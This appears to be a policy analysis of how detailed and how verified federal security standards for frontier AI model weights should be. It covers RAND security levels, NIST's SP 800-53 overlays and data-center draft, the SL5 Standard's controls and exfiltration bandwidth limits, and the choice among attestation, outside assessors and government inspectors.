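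A detailed standard also helps treat competitors equally. A company may spend less on security if it expects its rivals to do the same. Mitch and colleagues argue that common requirements reduce this temptation, as long as each company trusts that its rivals face them too. AI developers currently have no such common requirements. The security frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft together draw on six sources, including SP 800-53, RAND's 2024 report and guidance from the NSA. The companies also differ in how they measure a model's abilities and in which results would lead them to add protection.

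The same requirement can be harder for some companies to meet than for others. For example, a cap of 20 people is easy for a company with 100 employees to meet but hard for one with 5,000.

Critics of detailed standards usually object that companies will treat them as a list of boxes to tick. A cybersecurity expert told the RAND researchers that organizations under prescriptive rules may assume they are secure once they have completed the steps. This is a bigger danger for model weights than for most assets, because a foreign intelligence service can read a public standard and look for a route it does not cover, such as the backups in the example. Supporters of detail can reply that the list is only a minimum, and that a test attack would find some of what it misses. This is a good reply, but it concedes part of the argument, because a test attack measures an outcome rather than whether a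 company completed the prescribed steps.

The best argument for a flexible standard is that AI systems change quickly. A rule designed around today's servers could become useless, or even prevent a company from adopting a safer design. For some measures, drafters also have no settled practice to write down. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures in RAND's SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of security standards and guidance, and found no explicit standard for several, including monitoring how people and programs interact with the weights. NIST has started a pilot project, "Zero Drafts," to produce early drafts of AI standards more quickly. Mitch and colleagues warn that haste could lock in a method before anyone knows which is best.

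Flexible rules can also save money and make a company think about its own weak points. The researchers give the example of a university building that houses dangerous chemicals for research. Requiring a fence would make little sense on an open campus, while controlling who can enter the building might work better and cost less.

Much of what protects weights changes slowly, which weakens the argument that detailed rules would soon be outdated. Limiting access, keeping logs and requiring two approvals would have been good advice 20 years ago, and probably still will be after the next generation of chips. The drafters could put these measures in detailed rules and keep the flexible wording for newer technology.

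A standard that lets companies choose their own security methods also lets them spend too little on security. Someone therefore has to review each company's plan and decide whether it is adequate, and two reviewers may disagree. Companies that have to think carefully about their security may also look for ways to justify less of it.

### What suits a few large developers

Flexible rules can be hard for small organizations to follow. Smaller medical providers struggled to complete the risk assessments required under HIPAA, the law that protects health records, because they lacked the expertise. Frontier developers employ security specialists who can do this work. Officials could also review every developer's plan individually because there are so few developers, which would be impossible for the more than one million organizations that HIPAA covers. Mitch and colleagues likewise expect the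 small number of developers to allow more direct contact and more tailored oversight.

That removes two of the main practical objections to flexible rules, but a third remains. The researchers caution that the government may lack the technical expertise to write and update requirements for such fast-changing systems. Officials without that expertise would also struggle to judge a plan written by a developer's best engineers.

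Large developers can also afford to follow detailed rules, and their systems are similar in that they all store very large files on clusters of specialized chips and run most of their models for customers over the internet. The card industry's reason for writing detailed rules therefore applies fairly well to how developers store weights and control access to them. It applies less well to buildings, because some developers own their data centers and others rent space.

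How prescriptive the standard should be depends more on the attacker than on the size of the companies. The public would bear much of the harm from a stolen model, so a developer left to decide how much protection is enough has a reason to choose too little. But nobody can write a complete list of measures that would stop a capable state, because an intelligence service blocked on one route will try another.

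A sensible standard would specify the attacker and a minimum set of measures, and leave developers some freedom over the rest. At SL3, where RAND's experts disagreed mainly about details, the drafters could write precise rules for storage, access and approvals. At SL4, they could name the class of attacker and require each developer to propose how to stop it and get the proposal approved by someone outside the company.

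This would be a hybrid standard, but that label is not very informative because most security rules mix several types. Two more informative questions are who decides which attackers the standard must defend against and who must approve a substitute for a listed measure.

### Where the proposals fall

A standard's level of detail has little to do with how strict it is or whether it is mandatory. A rule that let 5,000 people copy the weights would be clear but would offer almost no protection, and a voluntary guide can be as detailed as a regulation. The table ranks proposals only by how much they would decide in advance for the developer, from least to most. The order of the middle rows is a matter of judgment.

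| Proposal | Who chooses the measures | Type |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1, both drafts | The developer, which may replace any practice with its own | Risk-informed, using the developer's own assessment |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint | The developer, in a published framework that must meet federal minimums | Depends on what the minimums contain |
| RAND's sketch of a government-enforced standard | The regulator for the baseline, the developer for defenses against foreign states | Hybrid |
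| RAND's sketches of a federal purchasing program and an industry certificate | Mostly the program's office or the industry body | Prescriptive, with tiers or some alternatives |
| Whitaker's plan | NIST, through SP 800-171 or something stricter | Closest to prescriptive |

NIST's guidance is at the flexible end. Under the second draft of NIST AI 800-1, organizations can meet the objectives "in a manner they deem appropriate and proportionate." NIST asks them to justify any substitute practice, which is similar to what the card industry requires, but the justification doesn't need an assessor's approval. EPIC (2024), a privacy advocacy group, asked NIST for strong incentives and accountability mechanisms to ensure developers faithfully adopt the practices. Without them, developers could decide for themselves how far to follow even very precise practices.

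Whitaker's plan is at the prescriptive end because it uses SP 800-171, an existing list of requirements. It is still not fully prescriptive, since contractors decide how to carry out many of them.

The industry certificate ranks surprisingly high. Mitch and colleagues reason that if developers help write the rules, the rules can be more specific and include alternatives to measures that are hard to carry out. PCI DSS is an example of companies accepting detailed rules that their own industry wrote. The researchers also expect such rules to be fairly lenient, because strict ones could deter companies from joining a voluntary scheme.

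Leniency may help a proposal pass. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis of laws and bills up to June 2026, the state bills that called for the most regulation failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. A detailed federal standard might therefore have a better chance if its first version mostly listed measures that leading developers already take.

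### RAND's hybrid standard

RAND's government-enforced standard is the most developed hybrid among these proposals. It has three parts. A regulator would set baseline measures in detail, perhaps at about SL3. It would add outcome-based requirements at roughly SL3 and SL4, such as keeping "sophisticated nation-state actors" from reaching, copying or altering the weights. It would also sort developers into tiers by the computing power they used to train a model:

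| Tier | Operations used in training | Security requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than $10^{26}$ | The detailed baseline and the outcomes, with a security plan for meeting both |
| 2 | $10^{23}$ to $10^{26}$ | The detailed baseline, with a security plan |
| 3 | Fewer than $10^{23}$ | The detailed baseline |

This is close to the division of responsibility that suits frontier developers, because the regulator would choose the threat to defend against and developers would choose some of the methods. The regulator would also review each security plan. But the sketch leaves three important questions open.

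One is how much a small developer must do. The lowest tier has no lower limit. By the usual estimate of $6ND$, training a model with seven billion parameters on two trillion tokens takes

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times (2 \times 10^{12}) = 8.4 \times 10^{22}$$

operations, which puts it in Tier 3. If the baseline really matched SL3, a university group with such a model would need a program to detect insider threats and an elite outside team to attack its systems. The researchers say only that the baseline "could" align with SL3, and they want requirements to be proportionate, so they may have had something lighter in mind for this tier.

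It is also unclear which foreign attackers a Tier 1 developer must stop. The attackers at SL4 and SL5 would both ordinarily count as sophisticated nation-state actors, but the sketch sets no target above SL4. A developer could meet SL4, lose its weights to a billion-dollar operation, and reasonably argue that it had followed the rules. The final wording should specify the class of attacker.

The detailed baseline would draw on NIST standards for AI security that did not exist when RAND published the sketch. Until NIST writes them, the prescriptive part of the hybrid will remain mostly unspecified.

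### Proposals that leave the choice to someone else

Several proposals, including Muehlhauser's call for especially strict security, do not specify how detailed the rules should be. The "cybersecurity standards" in Senator Romney's bill could be a list of measures or a set of goals. The NSA's proposed security playbook could contain exact settings for a storage system or general advice about insiders, and so could the recommendations of the board in Senator Warner's bill.

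A law that simply required SL3 would also be ambiguous, because it could require developers either to stop RAND's class of attacker or to adopt its list of measures. A developer might adopt every listed measure and still lose its weights to a criminal group with a million dollars. The developer would have complied if the law required only the measures, but the theft would be evidence of a violation if the law required stopping such attackers. Congress would need to specify which it meant.

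## Turning guidance into a list of security controls

Whether Congress requires specific measures or only a result, someone has to write the measures down, either as rules or as advice on what an inspector will accept. The likely starting point is NIST SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls for all kinds of computer systems, so drafters would have to pick out the controls that matter for weights, adapt them and add whatever is missing. NIST has started this work but has not published a list for companies that train models. The most specific list so far is a first draft from a nonprofit group.

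### From a catalog entry to a requirement

SP 800-53 sorts controls into families, such as access control (AC) and system and communications protection (SC). Each control has a number, and a second number in parentheses marks an "enhancement," which strengthens the basic control. For example, AC-3(2) is "dual authorization," the catalog's version of the rule that two people must approve any copy of the weights. It requires dual authorization for certain commands or actions, but the organization fills in a blank to specify which ones. A developer could write "changes to the payroll system" in the blank and satisfy the control without protecting its weights.

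An overlay fills in such blanks, which NIST calls parameters, for one kind of system. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, drafters can select a control, modify it, add guidance and set its parameters. In an outline of its first AI overlay, NIST (2026) also invited suggestions for controls missing from the catalog. The table shows what each step might produce for model weights. All the examples are invented except the last, which comes from the nonprofit group's draft.

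| Step | Example for weights |
|---|---|
| Select | Choose AC-3(2), dual authorization. |
| Set the parameter | Apply it to every command that copies, exports or decrypts the weights. |
| Modify | Require that neither approver manages the other. |
| Supplement | Explain that the storage system itself should block the copy, because a written policy cannot. |
| Add | Build the rooms that hold the weights to the government's specifications for secure intelligence facilities. |

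Starting from the catalog is practical because many organizations already apply SP 800-53 and have staff who check whether its controls work, so they could add an overlay to what they do now. An overlay also makes it easy to see which requirements are new.

A quicker option is to adopt an existing set of controls in full. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends this for developers with unreleased weights. They can choose NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, an approximate equivalent such as SP 800-172, or the high-impact baseline in SP 800-53B. Because the framework lists outcomes while the baseline lists particular controls, two companies could follow the same advice and end up with very different protection.

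The profile also points developers to SC-28, the control for protecting stored information, usually by encrypting it. Encryption protects the weights if someone steals a disk, but it does little against an engineer whose account can open the file, because the system decrypts it for her. A general baseline therefore still needs adapting to the ways people might steal weights.

Adding new controls is harder than adapting old ones. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, acknowledges that AI systems may need controls beyond those in existing security guidance, but says there is considerable uncertainty about which AI-specific attacks are feasible and which defenses work. This uncertainty is a reason to fill in the blanks in proven controls first.

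### NIST's AI overlays

NIST proposed its AI overlays in a concept paper in August 2025. Waters reported that the agency promised practical, implementation-focused measures. NIST planned for the overlays to cover five uses of AI: generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and AI development. Only the last is aimed at the companies that train models. The project's web page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists model weights among the components the overlays will address.

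The work is behind schedule. NIST first aimed to publish a draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it issued the outline instead and moved the target to the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June. On December 2 the project page still listed the January outline as the latest draft. The main change since January came in October, when NIST replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the project's title because an executive order of September 29 requires agencies to use the new term.

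The overlay for developers, NISTIR 8605C, is the fourth in a planned series of five reports. NIST expects to finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources." That would be three years after RAND published its list of measures for weights.

The January outline is for organizations that use predictive AI, and its two examples are systems for predicting when machines need maintenance and screening job applicants. It still gives some idea of how detailed the developer overlay might be. For AC-6, the "least privilege" control, NIST tells organizations to identify the minimum access that users, services, models and pipelines need. Listing models alongside users is useful because AI agents could act as insiders.

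The outline also includes SC-7(10), which requires an organization to prevent exfiltration (moving data out without permission) and to run exfiltration tests as often as it chooses. NIST planned to add only an explanatory discussion for AI, without specifying how often to test. If it did the same in the developer overlay, a company could still comply while testing its defenses against theft only once every five years.

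NIST's assumption that organizations start from the moderate baseline is a bigger problem. That baseline may suit a company with a hiring tool, but the general-purpose AI profile puts unreleased weights in the high-impact group. NIST has asked for alternatives and plans to revisit the assumption. It should at least use the high baseline for companies that train frontier models.

For the developer overlay, NIST proposes to match SP 800-53 controls to the practices in two of its other documents, SP 800-218A and the draft NIST AI 800-1. SP 800-218A should help, because it identifies the parts of a model that matter most for security and good ways to secure them. AI 800-1 will contribute less, because its second draft refers developers back to SP 800-53 for the details of protecting weights. A developer could read both AI 800-1 and SP 800-53 without learning, for example, how many people may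 copy a file, so NIST would have to write such details itself. It marks this mapping, too, as "resources pending."

The guidance will be voluntary, since NIST says companies can use as many or as few of the suggestions as apply to them.

### NIST's draft on AI data centers

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. NIST first responded on July 27, 2026, when it published a draft of SP 800-239 and asked for comments by September 25. The draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers. NIST already has an SP 800-53 overlay for supercomputers and wants to reuse it. Guo works in NIST's Computer Security Division and Tomlinson at CAISI, so the draft draws on expertise in both computer security and AI, which a standard for weights needs.

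Guo and Tomlinson divide a data center into four zones. The data storage zone holds models and training data, and the computing zone loads them onto AI chips and runs them. Users and outside systems connect through the access zone. Administrators control everything from the management zone.

This map could help drafters, because each zone gives a thief a different opportunity. An intruder in the storage zone can copy the file. In the computing zone, if the system fails to clear a chip's memory after a job, the next customer may be able to read what is left. In the management zone, administrators use small processors on each server that work independently of its operating system and can change its firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine. Someone who takes over one of those processors can bypass many of the server's ordinary defenses.

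But the draft specifies very little for weights. Guo and Tomlinson call model theft a major threat and say it is important to categorize the security requirements for weights, but do not categorize them. They recommend logging, confidential computing, human approval for critical actions, and "zero trust," which means checking all requests, even those from inside the network. None of these is a numbered control that an assessor could test. Their examples of human approval concern deploying the wrong model, not copying one. They also do not specify which class of attacker a data center should be able to stop.

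In the draft, Guo and Tomlinson overstate what zero trust can do when they write that it "prevents an attacker from accessing or stealing the AI model itself," even after one component fails. An employee with permission to read the weights would pass every check. Guo and Tomlinson treat insiders as a critical risk elsewhere in the draft, so NIST should soften this sentence before publishing the final version.

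The draft covers only the computing environment. NIST plans to cover the site perimeter, the building, the systems that control power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff in a related project. Their omission leaves large gaps in the protection of weights. Guo and Tomlinson describe threats from suppliers and insiders, but a data center could adopt all their recommendations and still not check its technicians' backgrounds or inspect its servers on delivery. They present the draft as groundwork for later guidelines and acknowledge that established standards for AI data centers do not yet exist, so the action plan's request is still mostly unmet.

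Assigning controls is also difficult because developers often rent space in someone else's data center. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), observes that NIST treats security as a shared responsibility but emphasizes the operator's duties more than the model owner's. The operator can lock the building and watch the network, but the developer decides which of its engineers can copy the weights. A final standard would need to assign each control to one company or the other, because otherwise each could neglect a task, such as checking the logs, on the assumption that the other was doing it.

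### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to a list of controls for weights. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that wants frontier developers to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1, dated March 2026, contains 43 controls in 10 families. All but one come from SP 800-53, and the other, an inventory of suppliers, comes from another NIST publication. The standard reprints NIST's text for each control and adds its own guidance. It also fills in some of the blanks in NIST's text.

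| Control | What the catalog requires | What the SL5 draft adds |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3(2) | Two people approve actions that the organization chooses. | For operations on weights, at least one of them must hold the highest clearance. |
| CM-7(5) | Only approved software runs. | On systems that can read the weights, the developer tests and digitally signs all code first. |
| PE-2(3) | Only authorized people enter without an escort. | Only people with the highest clearance may do so, and always at least two at a time. |
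| SC-8(5) | A protected system carries the network cables. | The rule applies even when the data on the cables is encrypted. |
| SC-29 | The system uses diverse technology. | Each link between sites has two encryption devices from different suppliers. |
| SC-49 | Hardware separates parts of the system. | The AI chip, rather than its server, controls who can read the chip's memory. |

The controls apply to nested areas. The outer area is a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Its equipment sits in rooms built to an adapted version of the government's rules for handling secret intelligence. The inner areas, called Weight Enclaves, contain the systems that need direct access to the weights, such as those that train and run the model. Each enclave stays within one building. Experiments that do not need direct access run outside the enclaves, under looser rules.

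A company that adopted all 43 controls still would not reach SL5, because the list includes only measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips. The plan is to add most of the ordinary controls later from the Defense Department's rules for classified cloud systems. The goal is for a company to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so.

The controls vary in detail. Ten of the 43, all on suppliers and hardware development, consist mainly of an instruction to apply existing NIST supply-chain guidance. The company also decides which models need SL5 protection and which commands need two approvals. That freedom is reasonable in a design for companies that want to protect themselves, but in a binding standard the government would have to make both choices. Otherwise, a company could comply by deciding that none of its models needed SL5 protection.

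Two of the rules are hard to combine. Everyone who uses the SL5 network must work in one of the secure rooms, but only people with the highest of five clearance levels, which is meant for custodians of the weights, can be there without an escort. As written, a company with 500 researchers on the network would have to clear all of them as custodians or have a custodian accompany them all day. The first option would weaken the system of levels and the second would take up much of the custodians' time, so a later version will probably have to relax one of the rules.

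The company grants the clearances. Each employee fills out a background form modeled on the one for government clearances, and the company screens people again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Thiergart and colleagues admit that a private company can learn only a limited amount this way and that it may need the government's help. They also have not settled how to screen people who are not US citizens, or whether privacy laws in California and Illinois allow enough monitoring.

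The biggest limitation of the SL5 draft as a federal standard is that it requires an isolated network, which rules out models that customers use over the internet. The draft is written mainly for a lab that is close to automating its own research, whose best model may be worth more inside the company than on the market. It could protect an unreleased model, but the government would need another list of controls, perhaps at SL3, for models already on sale.

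The contributors thanked in the document include the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic. They do not necessarily endorse it, but their involvement suggests that its authors at least heard which controls would be hardest to work under.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

In the SL5 version of SC-7(10), the control on exfiltration, Thiergart and colleagues add a physical limit on how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave, like the one RAND lists at SL4. Because hardware enforces the limit, an intruder who takes over the enclave's software cannot raise it, and it works even if nobody notices the intruder.

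Network engineers measure speed in bits per second and file size in bytes, with eight bits to a byte. The time $t$ that a file of $S$ bytes needs to get through a limit of $B$ bits per second is

$$t = \frac{8S}{B}.$$

For a file of one terabyte ($10^{12}$ bytes) and a limit of 100 megabits per second ($10^{8}$ bits per second), this gives

$$t = \frac{8 \times 10^{12}}{10^{8}} = 80{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 22 \text{ hours}.$$

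An intruder could start copying the weights on Saturday morning and finish before anyone came to work on Monday. At one megabit per second, copying them would take about 93 days.

| Outbound limit | One-terabyte file | Same model compressed to 250 gigabytes | Two gigabytes of research data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours | 2.7 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days | 27 minutes |
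| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days | 4.4 hours |
| 0.1 megabits per second | 2.5 years | 7.6 months | 1.9 days |

The third column matters because a thief does not need the original file. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, and engineers can usually round them to four with only a modest loss of quality. That makes the file a quarter of the size and cuts the 93 days to 23. A company that sets its limit using the full file will overestimate how long a theft would take by a factor of four.

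Thiergart and colleagues tell companies to set the limit according to the size of the model and the attackers they expect. Suppose a company thinks open models will catch up with its own in four months. Making the theft of a one-terabyte file take that long would require a limit of about 0.76 megabits per second. But RAND's SL5 attacker can work for years, and stretching the theft to two years would require a limit of about 0.13 megabits per second. Because models differ in size, a federal standard should specify the minimum time a theft must take rather than the speed, and it should base the calculation on the smallest usable version of the model. It should also specify how often to test for exfiltration, which the SL5 draft and NIST's catalog both leave to the company.

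Two other details could make the calculation wrong. If the company keeps copies in four enclaves, each with its own one-megabit limit, an intruder who gets into all four can take a quarter of the file from each in 23 days instead of 93. The limit should therefore apply to all copies of a model combined. The method also assumes that the weights are much larger than anything researchers need to send out. With a one-megabit limit, an intruder could take a small model's ten-gigabyte file in only 22 hours, and the authors say a company in this position needs other controls.

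A patient thief whom nobody notices will eventually get the whole file. But monitoring and the limit are more effective together. A thief who uses only a tenth of a one-megabit connection to blend in with normal traffic would need about two and a half years instead of 93 days.

The limit has no effect on a thief who carries the weights out of the building. A drive that holds a terabyte fits in a pocket, which is one reason the SL5 draft has such strict rules about who can be in the room. The limit also creates a new opportunity for theft, because data that exceeds it has to travel between enclaves on encrypted disks. Someone who steals one of those disks needs only its key to read it. A typical key is 32 bytes long and would pass through a one-megabit-per-second connection in less than a thousandth of a second. The company therefore has to protect the keys as carefully as the weights, and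 the draft includes them among the items that should need two approvals.

The limit also lets small files through. At about four bytes per token, one megabit per second is enough to send 2.7 billion tokens of text a day, which would be plenty for a rival to train its own model on the answers. The code for a new training method would take moments to send, so the limit protects the weights but not the algorithmic secrets that worry Whitaker.

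### What the limit costs researchers

The limit still allows those 2.7 billion tokens, so most researchers who only read a model's answers would hardly notice it. It would be a much bigger problem for those who study how a model works inside. For example, a model with 100 layers might produce 10,000 numbers in each layer for every token, at two bytes per number. All of these numbers together take up two megabytes per token, or two gigabytes for a 1,000-token document. As the last column of the table shows, exporting one document's numbers would take under three minutes at 100 megabits per second, but more than four hours at one megabit per second. At the slower speed, exporting the numbers for 1,000 such documents would take about six months.

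She could instead run her analysis inside the enclave and export only the results, as the SL5 draft recommends. But the draft prohibits interactive programming there, and the company must test and sign her code before it runs. A researcher who normally tries ten versions of an idea in an afternoon might have to wait for approval of each one.

Thiergart and colleagues also suggest saving bandwidth by removing a model's written reasoning from its responses. This would make safety research harder, since researchers often read that reasoning to find out why a model misbehaved. The reasoning is only text, so a company with a limit of one megabit could probably still include it.

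Companies that train one model at several sites would have the most difficulty. The sites must keep exchanging updates, and one update the size of a one-terabyte model would take 93 days to send at one megabit per second. The authors speculate that couriers could carry updates between sites on disks once a day, but they list this problem among their main open questions and have asked for better solutions. The problem affects real plans, since Microsoft already links data centers with dedicated fiber-optic cables so that they can train models together, according to Guo and Tomlinson.

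These drawbacks explain much of the disagreement among RAND's experts about whether such limits are worthwhile. A limit hinders researchers who are still training a model or studying its internals far more than it hinders the use of a finished model that only answers questions. The drafters could set different limits for the two cases, but a thief would then target the systems with the looser limit. Guo and Tomlinson don't address this problem and write only that some high-security data centers "can" limit the speed of their gateways.

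### Controls that need new hardware and buildings

Some of the SL5 controls require equipment that no company can buy yet. Under the draft, AI chips must protect the weights even when an attacker controls the server around them. Thiergart and colleagues report that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely partly on the server's main processor for this, and that chip companies do not promise protection against physical attacks. Customers have to ask for such features while the supplier is designing the chip, years before delivery. Nobody has fully solved a related problem, in which an attacker combines several permitted operations to leak data that no single operation could leak.

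Researchers are working on hardware to protect model weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls defending weights against the strongest attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security. It proposes new devices for places where today's protected processors are not secure enough.

Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposed in 2025 that the government take charge of filling such gaps. Nevo was the first author of RAND's 2024 report on weights. The proposal would have the White House coordinate the work and divide it among agencies:

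- The research agency DARPA would develop ways to rewrite insecure software and to prove mathematically that programs do what they should.
- DARPA and the National Science Foundation would pay for research on secure AI chips, and CISA or CAISI would run laboratories where specialists try to break into them.
- CISA would work out how to screen AI company employees and, with CAISI, write guidelines on access to weights, including limits on how fast data can leave.
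- The Commerce Department's export control bureau would map the supply chain and identify parts that come from a single source or a hostile country.
- The Defense or Energy Department would build secure data centers.

Nevo writes that no existing data center can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top state's highest-priority operations. The departments would start with a feasibility study and then build small pilot sites that could run models but not train them. In an emergency, a company could also move a newly trained model to a pilot site if it discovered that the model was dangerous. Full-scale centers would come later and cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them in partnership with companies, much as it does with the national laboratories.

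The plan addresses some of the problems that the SL5 standard could not solve alone. A company cannot change state privacy laws, for example, but Nevo suggests that employment law might need exceptions for this kind of screening and cites the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent. Government-owned data centers are the most debatable part of the plan, because companies would have to move their most valuable models into buildings they do not own, and officials would have to decide which competitors got the space.

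Nevo wants the government and companies to develop the tools now and decide later whether to use them. The program would not slow AI development by itself, which makes the plan easier to support. But Nevo leaves open whether companies would eventually have to adopt the tools, which won't protect anything unless they are used.

Even a company ready to use the tools would need time to switch. The SL5 Task Force hopes to cut the switch to six months. If a developer waited for test results before deciding to switch, its finished model would still be under weaker protection for those six months. A federal standard could avoid this by requiring developers to start the switch at least six months before they expect to finish training a model above a set threshold.

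## Who would verify that a developer complies

A rule that two people must approve every copy of the weights works only if the developer follows it, so someone has to check. The developer could vouch for itself, or it could be examined by an outside firm, a government inspector or a government team of hackers. Each is more independent than the one before, but usually costs more or learns more of the developer's secrets.

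### What NIST and EPIC left open

NIST AI 800-1 does not name a verifier. In Practice 7.2 of the first draft, NIST asks developers to regularly share information about how they manage risk, with at least the level of detail listed under each practice. For theft, that means the summaries and risk assessments listed under Objective 3. The recipients should be independent of the people who build and release the model and "empowered to provide accountability." NIST's only example of such power is the ability to disclose deficiencies publicly.

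The developer would choose these recipients, who could be professors, an advocacy group or a federal agency. They could judge only the documents they received, because NIST doesn't suggest letting them visit the company's buildings or question its engineers. In the earlier example, the company's backup technician can restore a copy of the weights onto his own disk. If the company hasn't noticed this, its documents won't mention it, and even an independent reader won't learn of it from them. Public disclosure is also a risky way to prevent theft, because thieves could exploit a publicized weakness before the company fixes it.

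NIST dropped both conditions in the second draft. Practice 7.2 now recommends that developers share information "as appropriate" with other developers, companies that deploy their models, and others in the supply chain, to advance the science of AI safety. Objective 7 still lists accountability among its purposes, but the practice no longer calls for anyone to hold developers accountable. Rival developers are badly placed to do so, because they have little reason to criticize a weakness they share and a company has good reason to hide its other weaknesses from them.

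The second draft does give outside auditors a role in a new section on the supply chain. NIST writes that auditors can help define standards and develop reliable ways to audit models, and that government agencies can help the auditing field grow. But it advises auditors to pay particular attention to four of the seven objectives, which do not include Objective 3, on unauthorized access. An auditor who followed this advice would concentrate on a model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards against misuse, and might never check who can copy the weights.

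NIST suggests that companies keep an internal summary of possible deficiencies in their risk management and any errors in their disclosures. This summary could help an assessor, who should ask for it first, although NIST intends it only for internal use.

The request for stronger accountability mentioned earlier takes up one sentence in the introduction of EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024). EPIC was right that NIST's draft lacked accountability, but it did not say anywhere in the comment who would hold developers to account. Its detailed recommendations concern bias, privacy, and the benefits and limits of open models. EPIC also wanted Objective 3 to cover data breaches, attempts to insert biases into a model, and prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a model reads. That would make verification harder, because an assessor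 would have to test how a model behaves as well as who can access its weights.

### The developer's own statement

An attestation is an organization's signed statement that it meets a requirement. It costs little and reveals no secrets to outsiders. The people who prepare it may also know things an assessor would need weeks to learn, such as which managers have granted exceptions to the two-approval rule. Mitch and colleagues' sketch of a government-enforced standard would accept self-certification for models trained with fewer than $10^{23}$ operations. Senator Banks's letters in April 2026 asked much larger companies for something similar, leaving them to judge whether they could secure their own weights.

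Two federal programs relied for years on organizations' own assessments, with poor results. In the early years of one, HIPAA, the Department of Health and Human Services carried out few formal audits, mostly after a complaint or a breach. When it started auditing a sample of organizations without such a trigger, it found widespread noncompliance, and many organizations lacked basic safeguards for electronic health records.

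The Defense Department used to let contractors attest to their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules. A 2019 audit of a sample of contractors found that they did not consistently use the required controls. Some lacked multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. The auditors also found poor handling of known software flaws and weak protection of sensitive information. The department now requires many contractors to undergo an outside assessment to win a contract.

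Neither case compares similar organizations with and without audits, so neither shows how much audits improve security. HIPAA also covers many small medical practices that, unlike frontier developers, have no security staff. The defense contractors are a closer comparison. Their contracts required them to follow a written list of controls, and the department still could not rely on their own reports of compliance.

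A company can sign a false attestation in good faith, as the one with the backup problem would, because nobody there has thought about backups. Precise wording would leave less room for error and evasion. The statement "We limit access to model weights" is almost impossible to disprove, but an inspector could check in an afternoon whether "on March 1, 23 employees could copy the weights, and every copy in the past year had two approvals." If a federal standard accepts attestations, its drafters should write the sentences that companies must sign.

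### Outside assessors

A third-party assessor is an accredited outside firm that checks compliance for a regulator, a buyer or a certification scheme. Mitch and colleagues include such firms in their sketches of a federal purchasing program and an industry certificate. An assessor can compare the list of people with access to the weights against the list of current employees, try to copy the weights with only one approval, and read the logs. It would find the backup problem if it asked for the location of every copy and watched someone restore one, but would probably miss it if the contract covered only the main storage system.

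Companies usually pay for their own assessments. In the purchasing program, the developer would choose its assessor from a list of accredited firms. A firm known for strictness could lose business, and one that specialized in frontier developers might have only ten possible clients. A regulator could reduce the pressure to be lenient by assigning assessors and changing them every few years.

Accreditation doesn't guarantee competence either. The payment-card industry uses automated scanners to look for weaknesses in merchants' networks. According to Mitch and colleagues, an independent evaluation found that some of these scanners did not consistently detect known flaws. Some businesses therefore received certificates despite serious weaknesses. The body that accredits assessors for AI developers could test them by hiding known flaws in a practice system and checking which assessors find them.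 The industry certificate would have a committee to set criteria for auditors' expertise and ethics, but a firm can meet such criteria on paper and still miss flaws.

A scanner detects faulty software and unsafe settings. Even a perfect one would miss much of what matters for protecting weights, such as whether two engineers approve each other's requests without reading them.

Outside assessment can also cause delays. FedRAMP, the program that authorizes cloud services for federal agencies, has struggled to keep up with applications. Some agencies got around the delays by using services it had not authorized. An agency that badly wanted a new AI model might do the same.

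Frontier developers are far fewer than cloud companies, but they change their products often. Under the purchasing program, a developer would need a reassessment after every major model update. If ten developers each made four such updates a year, assessors would have to do 40 reassessments annually. Many would be pointless for preventing theft, because a new model stored on the same servers, behind the same controls, is about as well guarded as the old one. Moving the weights to a new data center changes their security much more, even if the model stays the same, so a change in where or how a developer stores its weights would be a better reason for a new assessment.

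### Government inspectors

Government inspectors don't depend on the developer for business, and a law can give them the right to enter. Under the government-enforced standard, an expanded CAISI would be the regulator. Its staff would visit sites, interview security staff, developers and executives, and have employees walk them through training runs and the response to an incident. They would compare what they saw with the company's security plan. An inspector who asked the backup technician to demonstrate his nightly routine would have a good chance of spotting the problem.

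Employees could also report violations to the regulator in confidence, and the law would protect them from retaliation. This may be the only way to learn about some failures. For example, if one engineer has been using a colleague's password for months, the log will still record two approvals for every copy, but coworkers may know about it.

The main cost is staff, and HIPAA's regulator has rarely had enough. Its number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023 and at one point was only 60, while breaches and complaints rose sharply. In 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services found that the regulator's audits were too narrow to assess how well organizations protected electronic records. Inspectors with too little time tend to check whatever is quickest, which is often the paperwork.

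Regulators can save time by using reports to decide where to inspect. Nuclear plants, for example, report performance measures and security events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which concentrates its inspections on plants with repeated or serious problems. Mitch and colleagues would have AI developers report serious incidents within 72 hours of discovering them. Developers would also submit the results of regular network scans, and quarterly reports on smaller incidents and on how quickly they detect and respond to attacks.

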